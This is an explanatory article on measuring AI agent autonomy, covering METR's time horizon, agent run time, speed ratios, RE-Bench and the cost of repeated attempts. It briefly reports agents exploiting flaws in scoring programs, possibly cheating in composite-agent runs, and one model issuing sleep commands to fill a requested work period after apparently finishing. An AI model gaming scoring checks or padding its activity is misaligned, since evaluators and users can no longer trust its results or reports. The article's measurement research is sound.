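# Human task time and agent run time as measures of AI autonomy

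## Two ways to measure how much an agent does alone

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that can take actions, such as running programs, editing files, searching the web or sending messages, and that chooses each action based on the result of the last one. Companies now let agents work for minutes or hours at a stretch, and researchers measure how much an agent does alone in two ways. One is to measure the tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them. The other is to measure the agent's activity by how long it ran, how many actions it took or how much text it processed. The two are easy to confuse because both are often given in hours and minutes.

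The best-known measure based on human task time is the time horizon, from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research non-profit updates as it tests new models. METR says there that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long current agents can act autonomously. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead reports run time, the clock time between when the company's programming agent, Claude Code, starts working and when it stops. The same model can therefore have a time horizon of several hours and a longest run of under one hour, and this gap is not in itself evidence that anyone is holding the agent back.

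### What happens while an agent works

A language model by itself only takes in text and writes more of it. To turn it into an agent, developers add a scaffold (some writers prefer "harness"), software that gives the model tools and keeps it working step by step. Suppose a programmer types a request to repair a failing test. The scaffold sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a request to open the test file. The scaffold opens it, adds the contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model requests an edit, then a run of the test, receives the error message, requests a second edit, and continues until it writes a final answer. Each of these actions through software is a tool call. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops because it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.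 Some scaffolds also let an agent start other agents, known as subagents, which take on parts of the job and often run at the same time.

Models read and write in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one, and companies bill use by the token. Token counts depend heavily on whether they include input, because the scaffold sends the conversation back to the model at every step. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) gathered the logs of 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, between September 2025 and June 2026. At the median step, the model took in about 119,000 tokens of earlier conversation and wrote 214. Across all the logs, the models took in 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million, so the total count is nearly 300 times the output count.

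In the same logs, a request runs from a person's message to the agent's final answer, so it is close to a turn. The average request took 4.3 minutes and involved 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. A few very busy requests raise these averages considerably. The median request involved two tool calls, while the busiest 1% involved at least 113.

### Units for the task and units for the activity

Human task time is how long a skilled person needs, or is estimated to need, to complete a task. It is the same whichever agent attempts the task. An agent's time horizon is the human task time at which a curve that METR fits to the agent's results predicts it will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. In a note of January 2026, METR described it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. The method ignores the time AIs take, as Nguyen and Fithian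 (2026) state outright in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data.

Human task time measures serial work, so it does not add up across independent jobs. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. In a task of many hours, such as tracking down faults in a complicated system, each discovery changes what to do next. Agent run time, the clock time for which an agent works whatever it achieves, can be added up across jobs. One agent running for an hour makes one agent-hour, one running for eight hours makes an agent-workday, and ten agents running for an hour each make ten agent-hours, even if they run at the same time.

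Run time also depends on things that have little to do with the task, such as an instruction to keep working for a set time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) added a sentence to each task asking the agent to work for a full stated period, and varied the period. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran 12.1 times as long, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ran only 1.9 times as long and mostly took the time the task needed. Astra did not always spend the extra time working. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers reviewed and could classify, the agent issued a sleep command after it appeared to have finished.

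A long run is also not necessarily a successful one, so run time without results doesn't show whether an agent accomplished anything. In *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark on the analysis of biological images, runs with an outcome score below 0.1 lasted a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for runs scoring at least 0.5. Longer and shorter runs of any single task scored about the same, so the difference probably arises because agents take longer on hard tasks and fail them more often.

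### Converting one into the other

The two families do meet wherever a person and an agent have completed the same task. If the person needs *h* minutes and the agent *a* minutes, the speed ratio is

s = h / a

and *T* minutes of successful running cover about *s* × *T* minutes of human work. Take an invented task that a person finishes in 120 minutes and an agent in 20. The speed ratio is 6, and half an hour of successful running on similar tasks covers about three hours of human work. Division by *s* goes the other way: at the same ratio, a task that takes a person nine hours would take the agent an hour and a half, on the attempts that succeeded.

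Measured speed ratios are hard to find. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, but it does not publish exact times, which vary greatly with the company serving the model and the agent's setup. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) gives a measured figure for office-type tasks that both people and agents attempted. Where both succeeded, the agents took 88.3% less time, or 11.7% of the human time, which makes the speed ratio 1/0.117, or about 8.5. Counting only these tasks favors the agents, whose success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than those of the people.

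Six things break the simple conversion:

- A failed run uses up minutes and covers no human work, so if half of the 20-minute runs in the invented case fail, the agent runs for 40 minutes per finished task and the ratio falls from 6 to 3.
- Somebody who runs the agent five times on the task and keeps the best result has spent 100 minutes of running, not 20, on 120 minutes of human work.
- If three agents share the task and finish it after 20 minutes on the clock, they have used a full agent-hour, and the ratio is 6 by the clock but 2 by agent time.
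- An agent that waits for a program to finish is still running, although it is doing nothing that a faster model could speed up.
- When an agent stops to ask a question, the wait for a reply may or may not count as run time, and the minutes the person spends answering and checking usually appear in neither *h* nor *a*.
- Speed ratios differ by task: if a second task takes both person and agent 60 minutes, then 80 minutes of running cover 180 minutes of human work, whereas the plain average of the two ratios, 3.5, would suggest 280.

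In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), running tools took 54% to 73% of the clock time for every model tested. If 12 of the invented agent's 20 minutes go on tools, a model that writes twice as fast saves only four minutes and raises the ratio from 6 to 7.5. In the developers' logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, only 4% of tool calls lasted longer than a minute, but those calls made up 85% of all tool time.

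How fast a model writes is partly a commercial setting. Anthropic says a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as quickly as the regular version, so the same work takes less time. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed comparison of agents that operate a desktop computer, re-timed existing runs as though every model wrote 100 tokens a second. At that speed, GPT-6 Astra was faster than Anthropic's Opus because it wrote fewer tokens per task (1,579 against 1,795). A speed ratio measured on one company's servers in one month may not hold on another company's.

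Variation between tasks is harder to correct for, since people and agents find different things difficult. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), another benchmark of desktop work, agents took more steps on tasks with longer estimated human times. The share of tasks on which agents needed 301 to 450 steps rose from 18.9% among tasks easy for people to 42.9% among those hard for people. Yet 44.4% of the tasks that were easy for people were hard for agents. Applying one average ratio to a mix of tasks will overstate the human labour in some and understate it in others.

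The numerator, human time, is also uncertain because skilled people take different amounts of time on the same task. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human time also depends on what is counted. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, sorts tasks into tiers from under a minute to over a week of human time, excluding time the person would spend passively waiting. Dividing that human time by an agent's full clock time, which includes waiting, makes the ratio too low.

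People also spend time supervising agents, so an agent with a high speed ratio may not save its user any time. In the study behind the 8.5 figure, people who handed whole tasks to AI tools worked 17.7% slower than people who used none, partly because they had to check and correct the output.

### Difficulty, activity and latitude

Neither human task time nor agent run time measures autonomy itself, if autonomy means how far an agent decides and acts without a person's involvement. That third quantity is best called latitude. An agent that runs for three hours while an engineer reads and approves every command has very little latitude, while one that reads a message and places a financial order within seconds, with nobody looking, has a great deal.

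*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats latitude as a design decision, the extent to which developers intend an agent to operate without its user. Its scale is based on the user's role, from an operator who does the long-term planning to an observer who leaves every decision to the agent. Anthropic treats latitude as a property of the whole deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, the user's supervision habits and the product's design. It also had Claude rate the autonomy visible in nearly a million individual tool calls on a scale of 1 to 10. Calls that executed cryptocurrency trades for profit averaged 7.7, and calls that moved containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9. Anthropic uses these ratings only for comparison and cannot tell whether the trades were real, but the ratings show that an agent can have high latitude in an action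 that may take almost no time.

Some definitions of autonomy don't separate the two quantities. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level as the highest task complexity at which it succeeds, from start to finish, above a set rate. A benchmark can measure this, but an agent whose owner approves every step scores the same as one that works unsupervised. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such definitions, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, and supports the view that these are insufficient without a measure of how much user involvement the agent requires. The distinction also matters for engineering. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, longer tasks mostly strain an agent's handling of context and state, while greater independence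 mostly strains verification, logging and recovery from mistakes.

Some claims also make sense only if capability is defined separately from latitude, such as the claim that agents could do more alone than people let them do. In its *Economic Index* report of January 2026, Anthropic (2026) accordingly measured task complexity, the autonomy that users gave Claude and Claude's success separately.

Before comparing two figures for how much an agent does alone, whether in human hours, minutes of run time or tokens, readers therefore need to know what each one measures, which tasks it covers, what success rate it is based on, and how much human help the agent had.

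## METR's time horizon in human hours

METR's time horizon expresses an AI agent's success on tasks in hours of human work. METR, a non-profit, assembles a set of tasks, pays skilled people to do them, and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on the same tasks several times and fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human times. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve reaches a chosen success rate. The agent's own speed doesn't affect the result as long as the agent stays within METR's limits on time and tokens.

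### The tasks and the people timed on them

The tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems; HCAST, a broader collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks; and a group of shorter software tasks that METR wrote itself. The original March 2025 suite had about 170 tasks. Version 1.1, which METR released in January 2026, has 228, grouped into 79 families of related tasks. The shortest involve little more than looking up a fact, others involve writing a function or training a classifier, and the longest take a person up to 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the answer.

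METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A typical task gets about four human attempts. METR discards the failed ones and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two times is the square root of their product. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the arithmetic mean is two and a half. The geometric mean gives less weight to a single very slow attempt, which matters because people's times on the same task vary widely.

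Some tasks had no usable human completion time, for instance because too few people succeeded. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks.

### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR chooses a scaffold for the agent, tries the agent on a small practice set to fix failures unrelated to its ability, and then runs it six times on every task in the main set. Software and staff look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, and reviewers re-score those runs where necessary. Each run is then recorded as a success or failure, along with the human time for its task.

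METR fits a logistic curve to the list. If *t* is the human time in minutes and *p* is the agent's chance of success on tasks of that length, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number α is higher for stronger agents, and β describes how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer, since each doubling of human time subtracts β from the left side. The fitting procedure picks the α and β that make the observed results most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that many variants of one problem don't dominate. To find the time horizon at a success rate *q*, METR sets *p* equal to *q* and solves for *t*:

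t(q) = 2^[(α − ln(q / (1 − q))) / β]

At 50% the logarithm is zero, and the time horizon is simply 2^(α/β).

A hypothetical agent with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a 50% time horizon of 2^7, or 128 minutes. At 80% the logarithm is ln 4, about 1.39, and the time horizon drops to about 26 minutes. The same curve predicts that the agent will succeed on 92% of attempts at 8-minute tasks, 77% at 32-minute tasks and 23% at tasks of eight and a half hours. The agent would therefore fail almost a quarter of its attempts at half-hour tasks, even though its 50% time horizon is about two hours.

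The 80% time horizon is calculated from the same fitted curve as the 50% time horizon, and two numbers determine that whole curve. Suppose a new version of the invented agent does better on very long tasks and no worse on short ones, and the refitted curve is flatter, with β = 0.5 and a 50% time horizon of 150 minutes. Its 80% time horizon would then be 22 minutes, lower than before. Thomas Kwa, one of the main authors of the method, warns of this effect in METR's note of January 2026. He adds that measuring a 99% time horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, with errors in the tasks themselves well under 1%.

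A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average over tasks that the AI does reliably, tasks that it reliably fails and tasks on which its results vary. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The pattern holds across the data. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI on one task would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Somebody who wants to hand over work often needs to know which two-hour tasks the agent can do, and they can't learn that from the time horizon.

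### How the conventions change the hours

METR's contractors start each task without the context an engineer has in an ordinary job, such as knowledge of the code, memory of earlier conversations and habits that nobody wrote down. METR says its human times therefore probably overestimate how long an expert would take, and it compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. A company that gives such a task to an agent may save less than two hours of its own engineer's time. The strongest engineers, such as those at AI companies, would also be faster than METR's contractors.

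Other conventions make the hours shorter. METR leaves out failed attempts because contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if a competent person works for five hours without finishing, that is some evidence that the task takes more than five hours. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, can account for such attempts, and METR accepts that it would lengthen the measured times. When ErnestScribbler included failed attempts, time horizons rose by 28–47%. Replacing the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean would raise the average human times by about another 25%.

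These adjustments affect the trend much less than they affect any single model's time horizon. Doubling every human time adds one to every log₂ *t*, which shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape and doubles every model's time horizon. The ratio between an old model's horizon and a new model's stays the same, and so does the time it takes for horizons to double. That explains why a systematic error could shift the horizons in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis by more than a factor of two, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

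An error that grows with the length of the task doesn't cancel in this way. Timing long tasks takes a lot of specialists' work. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours. METR therefore relies more on estimates for long tasks, which determine the time horizons of the newest models. A consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent speed-up in progress in 2025, a point METR's note credits to Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's.

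If the best time horizon goes from 1 hour to 16 hours in a year, it has doubled four times, or once every three months. If experts' guesses for the long tasks were twice the true human times, the real end point is 8 hours, and the time horizon has doubled only three times, or once every four months. Kwa thinks the long-run trend is still fairly safe because the lengths of the tasks differ by a factor of roughly 10,000, which is far larger than any plausible error. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks appear shorter than they are and make the estimated doubling time wrong. Checking this would require METR's own records.

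### How precise the figures are

In late 2025 METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR computes such intervals by bootstrapping, in which it repeatedly draws a random selection of tasks from its suite, refits the curve and records how much the estimate changes. When a selection contains more hard tasks, the estimated time horizon falls. In METR's note, Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the model's true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

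The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks but treats each human time as exact. Including the uncertainty in the human times widens the interval by 14%, according to ErnestScribbler.

| Model | Version of the suite | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.0 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1 | about 4.9 h | 2.7 to 10.4 h |
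| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces the figures for Opus 4.5 under the larger suite from METR's data file. The central estimate barely moved, but the interval became much narrower. This gain in precision did not last, because Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards and solved so many of the tasks that its 50% point lay near the end of the range. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) revisits her own forecasts and warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally. There are few very long tasks, and their human times are more often guesses.

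METR had anticipated the shortage. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less, and when it announced version 1.1, METR (2026) acknowledged that the new suite also had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In May 2026 it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing suite. So by the middle of 2026 METR could show that the strongest models had long time horizons but could not reliably measure how long they were.

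### Why a thousand one-hour problems are not a thousand-hour task

METR requires a task to be a coherent unit of work that is hard to split into independent pieces. It therefore counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching ten million words of text for particular items also doesn't count as one long task, because a developer could split the search across many simultaneous requests to a model.

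The rule also keeps sets of short problems from distorting the time horizon. Suppose an agent gets each one-hour problem right 99% of the time. Its chance of getting all thousand right is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If METR counted the set as one task and required a perfect score, the agent would almost certainly fail, which would add nothing to what the 99% success rate already shows. If METR instead required only most of the answers to be right, the agent would pass a "thousand-hour" task with the skills needed for a one-hour task.

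The time horizon can badly understate how much work an agent gets through. A company that runs an agent on a thousand separate problems overnight may replace a thousand hours of human labour, although the agent needs a time horizon of only about an hour to succeed on half of them. The time horizon can also overstate an agent's work, because most months-long projects involve colleagues and managers, while every task in METR's suite is self-contained. Kwa points out that a three-year time horizon would therefore have no single correct meaning, since METR has no tasks that involve repeated exchanges with a person. It could mean that the agent matches a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it does the whole job alone.

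### What METR says about the agents' own speed

Agents are typically several times faster than people, which METR attributes mostly to their taking fewer steps. Agents often write the code in one go where a person would write a little, test it and revise it, and they need to look up fewer things. Many also write code much faster than a software engineer. Because METR doesn't publish exact run times, outsiders have no measured speed ratio for the best-known set of tasks.

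METR's statement about speed covers only tasks that the agents complete. At the 50% time horizon, half of the attempts fail by definition, and METR gives no figure for how long those attempts last. Suppose an agent with a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes works five times as fast as a person when it succeeds, so that a successful run on a task of that length takes about 58 minutes. If failed runs last as long as successful ones, the agent runs for nearly two hours per completed task, and the speed ratio falls to 2.5. If failed runs last twice as long, it falls to about 1.7. These ratios are averages over many tasks. The agent fails some tasks every time, so running it again on those uses more hours and may never produce anything.

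Time horizons also leave out the time that people spend on the agent's work. METR's note says that converting time horizons into a research speedup would require measuring how long a person spends writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing code by hand during an assisted task. Logs of real use or screen recordings could provide that data, but a benchmark can't. The note also argues that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if an agent needs half as many interventions, its remaining failures are probably more complicated and take more human labour to fix.

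### Whether an hour is always the same amount of difficulty

METR's chart plots time horizons on a scale where each doubling takes up the same space, and many readers extend the line into the future. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the rapid-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, has called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Such extrapolation works best if each doubling represents about the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has this property. He notes that a rise of one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, whereas a step on an AI benchmark may be a large improvement at one point on the scale and a small one at another.

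Nguyen and Fithian tested the point for human time, using METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced that straight-line assumption with a spline, a smooth curve joined together from several pieces, which they allowed to bend but never to fall:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

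The function *f* converts human time into difficulty and is the same for all 26 AIs. A second model adds item-response theory, which school exam designers use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together. In this model, a task's difficulty depends on *f* but can also vary by task family and by individual task. The model also accounts for repeated runs by one AI on one task tending to end the same way.

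The fitted *f* is close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's suite, a half-hour task is on average hardly more difficult for an AI than a three-minute one. Moving from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. A small gain in ability can also move the 50% point across most of the flat range, which makes the time horizon jump. For example, the AIs with time horizons of 4 and 15 minutes differ less in their chances of success at every length than one would expect from the chart.

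To check that the bend was real, they fitted the models to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results for the rest, repeating this until every family had been held out. Both models predicted better than the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures, though for most individual AIs the difference was too small to be certain. Most of the improvement came from AIs from around the time of GPT-4, with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The straight line and the bent curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the finding affects the early part of the chart more than the multi-hour figures of 2026.

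The second model also gives each AI a general ability score that doesn't depend on converting anything into minutes. After rescaling, those scores match METR's published time horizons almost perfectly, more closely than the model's own time horizons do. METR's straight-line method may therefore measure overall ability on the suite and express it in minutes that shouldn't always be taken literally.

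In some other collections of tasks, length predicts difficulty weakly or not at all. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark made of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's success rate, although price should be a decent guide to the hours involved. Kwa, who reports this, says he still doesn't know why. When METR tried its method on questions about videos, human time was also a poor guide to success, and Mertens and colleagues found a weak link between the two on a broad range of economically relevant work, as Nguyen and Fithian recount. Where the method does work, time horizons differ greatly between fields. Kwa puts those for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times below those for software, largely because models have poor vision.

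In METR's reply, Kwa accepts that time horizons are imprecise and don't suit every kind of task, but argues that the rate of improvement on software and research tasks is clear because the measured horizons range from seconds to hours. In January 2026 he stood by a long-run doubling time of six to seven months, and by an extrapolation in which AIs would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the growth either. They found that human time predicts success well on METR's suite overall. The method doesn't build in the steady rise, because a model's release date isn't used to fit its curve. They warn, however, that tasks much longer than the present ones may not stay on the straight line, and that a flat or steep stretch there would make time horizons jump or stall without a matching change in ability.

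### The update of November 2026

METR has now extended the measurement with harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The best figure in March 2025 was about one hour. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months takes about 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which fits a pace that has quickened since 2025.

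On the older trend, time horizons double every six to seven months and grow three to four times longer in a year. At the newer pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, they grow about ten times longer in a year. If the newer pace continued, models would go from 27 hours to Kwa's working month of 167 hours in a little under ten months, reaching it in the second half of 2027 instead of 2030.

The human completion times behind the new measurement are less reliable than those used in 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the times in the new suite are mostly estimates, whereas METR had timings for most tasks in the old one. If the estimates for the longest tasks were wrong by a factor of 1.5, the 27 hours could be 18 or 40. Faisal describes tasks that take a person about a working week, which is closer to 40 hours than to 27. At the reported pace, though,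 the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.5 in about two months, so an error of that size would shift the date at which models reach a given task length by only about two months, provided the error didn't keep growing with the length of the tasks.

METR also tested work that no program can score, which the time horizon leaves out. It had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results are substantially worse when people judge the whole work than when automatic tests do. For the update, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its own researchers could use, and had staff score the designs. Faisal reports that none was good enough to use, although Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on a task where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are "much harder to study,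 and especially to quantify".

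## RE-Bench, where people and agents had the same clock

Unlike METR's time horizon, RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, gave people and agents equal time budgets on the same machine-learning engineering tasks. Agents could divide their budget into several short attempts and keep the best one. They scored higher than people when the budget was small and lower when it was large (METR 2026). The result also depends heavily on how many attempts the agent gets.

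### Seven tasks without a finish line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, describes the seven RE-Bench tasks. Two ask the participant to write faster code, one by speeding up a script that fine-tunes a language model without changing what it does, and the other by computing a long running sum on a GPU. Others ask for the best possible model, for example by repairing one whose embedding table has been scrambled or by turning the old GPT-2 into a chatbot. In another, the participant has to predict the best shape for a large model from training runs less than a fiftieth of its size. None of the tasks has a natural end, because the participant can always try to improve the result.

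People had eight hours to score as high as they could, so METR measured their results over a fixed time. On most of METR's timed tasks, people instead try to finish as fast as they can. People in RE-Bench could also use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

METR later included the seven tasks in its time horizon by rating each one at eight hours and setting the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that beats this average passes whether it takes one hour or all day. Some of the people whose scores were averaged would fail because they scored below the average.

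### Why the winner changed with the budget

An agent that makes several short attempts starts from the beginning each time. Its best score can't fall, but each new attempt is less likely than the one before to set a record. A person who works for eight hours may spend the first hour reading and setting up, and then builds each improvement on the previous one.

Suppose that each half-hour attempt by an agent earns a random score, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected best score from *k* attempts is then k / (k + 1). That is 0.67 after one hour (two attempts), 0.89 after four hours (eight attempts) and 0.97 after 16 hours (32 attempts). Suppose also that a person's score rises by 0.1 an hour and can go above 1. The person scores 0.1 after one hour, 0.4 after four and 1.6 after 16. The person's score equals the agent's expected best at nine and a half hours, when both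 are 0.95.

METR's own explanation, the apple-picking model, is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, much as a short picker can reach only the lower apples. If an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice won't double the gain, because the second run mostly looks for improvements that the first has already found. For the same reason, an agent does worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on, whereas earlier human work makes no difference to how agents compare with people.

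In July 2026 METR turned the crossing point into a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget in dollars at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two frequent contributors suggested that a gain of one percentage point takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR ran six agents on a recent record-holding program. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, which would pay for 20 hours of human work and a gain of a little over 1%.

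METR calls its figure for human effort highly uncertain. Its setup was also probably wasteful, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Cheaper experiments would make the budget last longer, but METR doubts they would raise the best speed an agent reached.

The strongest agents in that trial used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models have since come out. In the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. METR notes that when agents match people at every budget, the two curves never cross and the expenditure horizon is undefined. But the speedrun is a harder test than most benchmark tasks, because contributors had set 78 records before METR's agents started.

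People and agents can also share a clock by working together. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours of active time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a task much like the one in RE-Bench. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The clock counted only the person's active time, so the result doesn't show how long the agents ran.

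### What repeated attempts cost

Keeping the best of several attempts is common outside benchmarks too, and it changes the conversion between agent run time and human task time. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability *p*, takes *a* minutes an attempt whether or not it succeeds, and tries again after each failure. If the attempts are independent, meaning that a failure says nothing about the next try, the expected agent time to a success, *T*, is one attempt plus, with probability 1 − p, the same expected time again:

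T = a + (1 − p) × T, so T = a / p

With a human task time of *h* minutes, the speed ratio becomes

s = h × p / a

Suppose a person finishes a task in five hours, while an agent takes 40 minutes per attempt and succeeds half the time. Counting only the successful attempt, the speed ratio is 300 / 40, or 7.5. Including failed attempts, the agent needs 80 minutes on average, and the ratio drops to 3.75. The agent's total time also varies widely. Half of such tasks need only one attempt, but one in 16 needs more than four, which takes over two hours and 40 minutes.

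Someone also has to check whether each attempt worked. If each check takes 15 minutes, two attempts take half an hour of a person's time, so the agent saves at most four and a half of the five hours. If the agent sits idle during the checks, the work takes 110 minutes of clock time and the ratio is 2.7.

The five hours usually leave out failed attempts as well, because METR times only the people who succeed. On one large group of tasks, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful human attempts out of about 460, or 62%. If failed attempts lasted as long as successful ones, a manager who paid contractors until one succeeded would pay for about eight hours of work for each five-hour task, and the agent's ratio would go back up to 6. This correction is probably too large, because the pay scheme gave contractors a reason to give up early and move on, which often made their failures short.

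### Always, never and sometimes

The formula a / p fails when the agent can't do the task at all. The GPT-5 agent that METR tested always failed about a third of the tasks of around two hours, always solved another third and varied on the rest. Suppose that it succeeds half the time on the varying third. One attempt at each task then succeeds on

1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 50%

of tasks, which looks the same as an agent with an even chance on every task. With four attempts, an agent with an even chance each time would solve 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. The agent with the split solves

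1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5⁴) = 65%

and can never get past two-thirds, however often it tries. The table applies the split to the invented five-hour tasks, with 40 minutes an attempt and an agent that stops as soon as it succeeds.

| Attempts allowed per task | Solved if attempts are independent | Solved with the split | Agent minutes per solved task, with the split | Speed ratio, with the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
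| 1 | 50% | 50% | 80 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 75% | 58% | 103 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 94% | 65% | 142 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 67% | 220 | 1.4 |

If the attempts were independent, the speed ratio would stay at 3.75 in every row. With the split it keeps falling, because the agent spends a growing share of its time on tasks it will never solve. Going from one attempt to four adds about 52 minutes of agent time per task and solves another 15% of the tasks. Each additional solved task therefore takes almost six hours of agent time, longer than the five hours a person would need. The extra attempts may still be worth running, since an agent-hour can cost much less than an hour of an engineer's time.

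A different model may help where another attempt by the same model doesn't. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR constructed a hypothetical composite agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. Its time horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR warns that the composite is heavily biased upwards, because it uses the luckiest agent for each task, chosen after the results were known, and may include runs in which the agent cheated. METR also doubts that anyone could build such an agent if each task allowed only one attempt. Even so, the figure suggests that other models can do some of the tasks that one model always fails.

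### Attempts at the same time, and choosing between them

An agent can make its attempts at the same time. If four copies start together on the invented task, the person waits 40 minutes and the copies use 160 minutes of agent time. When one of them succeeds, the speed ratio is 7.5 by the clock and 1.9 by agent time. Including the time spent on tasks that all four copies fail, agent time rises to 248 minutes per solved task, compared with 142 when the attempts run in sequence. Running them together uses more agent time because the agent can't stop at the first success. Someone in a hurry will care about the clock, and whoever pays for the computing will care about agent time.

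These calculations assume that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. RE-Bench made this easy because a program could score each attempt by timing the script or testing the model. Without such a check, four attempts are little better than one. In the invented example, a person who picks one of the four results at random is right 50% of the time, the same as with one attempt.

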